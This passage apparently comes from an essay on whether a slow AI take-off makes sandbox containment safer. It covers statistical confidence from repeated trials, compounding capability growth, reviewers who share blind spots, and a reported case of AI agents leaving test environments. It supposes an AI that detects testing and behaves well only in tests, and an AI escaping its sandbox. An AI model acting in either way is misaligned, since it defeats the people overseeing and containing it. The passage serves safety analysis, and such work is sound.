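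Gradual improvement also lets people use tests of one version to judge the next. If an AI behaves well in 300 independent trials, they can be about 95 per cent confident that it misbehaves in fewer than 1 per cent of such situations. That result is still useful evidence about a version that is 9 per cent more capable, but very weak evidence about one that is 16,000 times as capable. Cannell's idea of testing each new algorithm in a new simulation also depends on gradual improvement.

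But the time only helps if people use it. Growth of 9 per cent a fortnight still compounds to tenfold in a year and a hundredfold in two. If nobody strengthens the sandbox, a slow take-off produces the same AI behind the same barrier, just later. A change of 9 per cent may also be too small to notice. METR's time horizons are much less precise than that, so a reviewer who compared each version only with the one before might never see a reason for concern. It would be better to compare each version with the one the builders designed the sandbox for.

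The figure of 94 per cent is optimistic too, because it treats the reviews as independent. If the reviewers don't understand a certain kind of mistake, they will miss it in all 26 reviews. And if the AI can tell when people are testing it, which the first premise allows, 300 good results may show only how it behaves in tests.

A slower take-off still leaves people to choose between a sealed sandbox and a useful one, and it may make that choice harder. After a year of good results, people will be more inclined to act on the AI's answers without checking them, and to give it more access so that it can do more.

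Stanciuc (2026) reported in *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic* that AI agents had left test environments at both companies that year, although no take-off had occurred. Sandboxes can evidently fail for ordinary reasons, so the case against relying on them doesn't depend on a fast take-off. But these failures don't confirm the argument from fast take-off, which is that a sandbox will hold early versions of an AI and fail against a much more capable one. A sandbox that fails without any take-off was inadequate from the start, and such failures could happen just as easily if self-improvement soon levels off.

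Ordinary failures are more likely during a slow take-off, because the sandbox has to work for longer. If the chance of a failure is 1 per cent a month, the total chance is about 30 per cent over three years and roughly 0.1 per cent over three days. But an early failure in a slow take-off would involve a weaker AI, and people would have a chance to fix the sandbox before they put a stronger AI in it.
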